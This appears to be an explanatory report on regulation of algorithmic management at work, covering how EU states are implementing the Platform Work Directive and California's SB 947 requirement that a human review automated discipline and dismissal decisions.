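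The directive covers digital labour platforms, not every workplace with a machine coordinator. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, such a platform provides a service at least partly by electronic means and at a recipient's request. It must also organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated monitoring or decision-making. A courier app clearly qualifies. A hospital that uses software only to roster its own nurses probably does not, although The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that many companies outside the gig economy may meet the definition.

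Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law by late November.

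This delay affects workers because a directive, unlike the GDPR, which applies directly throughout the EU, does not by itself impose duties on a private company. A courier in Germany therefore cannot simply cite Article 11 to a platform and demand a review. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany was fined €34 million in 2025 for delays with an earlier directive on whistleblowers. However, the fine goes to the EU budget, not to the workers who went without protection.

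Even the countries that acted on time may differ in what they offer. Before Estonia passed its law, its economic affairs minister said in ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* that the country would implement the directive at the minimum required level. He emphasised that platforms would have to justify blocking a courier's or driver's account, and that an algorithm must not be able to take away someone's livelihood without explanation. These protections concern dismissal, but most of a courier's dealings with the software are about which deliveries to do.

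#### California's law on discipline and dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. As National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result. They may not use the result if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

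The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output, and must name someone to contact. On request, the employer must also describe the employee's data that the system used. However, the human check comes before the decision takes effect, and the contact person may be able to supply information but not reverse the dismissal.

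California's SB 947 does not regulate ordinary task allocation, but it bars employers from using automated systems to break other labour or safety laws, so an allocation that was already illegal remains illegal when software makes it. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have covered job assignments, hiring, promotions and evaluations, and would have applied to independent contractors as well as employees. Newsom objected to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", as Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

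The law may still help a worker who refuses an allocation. Suppose software flags a warehouse picker for skipping items, and her employer wants to discipline her mainly because of that flag. A person would first have to corroborate the flag, and might discover that the aisle was flooded. This protection would not help her get a different picking list the next day.

How well human review works depends on what the reviewer consults. SB 947 lets the reviewer use either the data behind the system's output or other supporting information, such as personnel files and interviews. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software reads an employee's timecards and flags chronic absence, but her file shows that she was on protected leave. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would confirm the mistake. The law also does not define "primarily"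 relying on a system, so an employer could argue that the software's output was one factor among several and that the duties to corroborate and notify did not apply.
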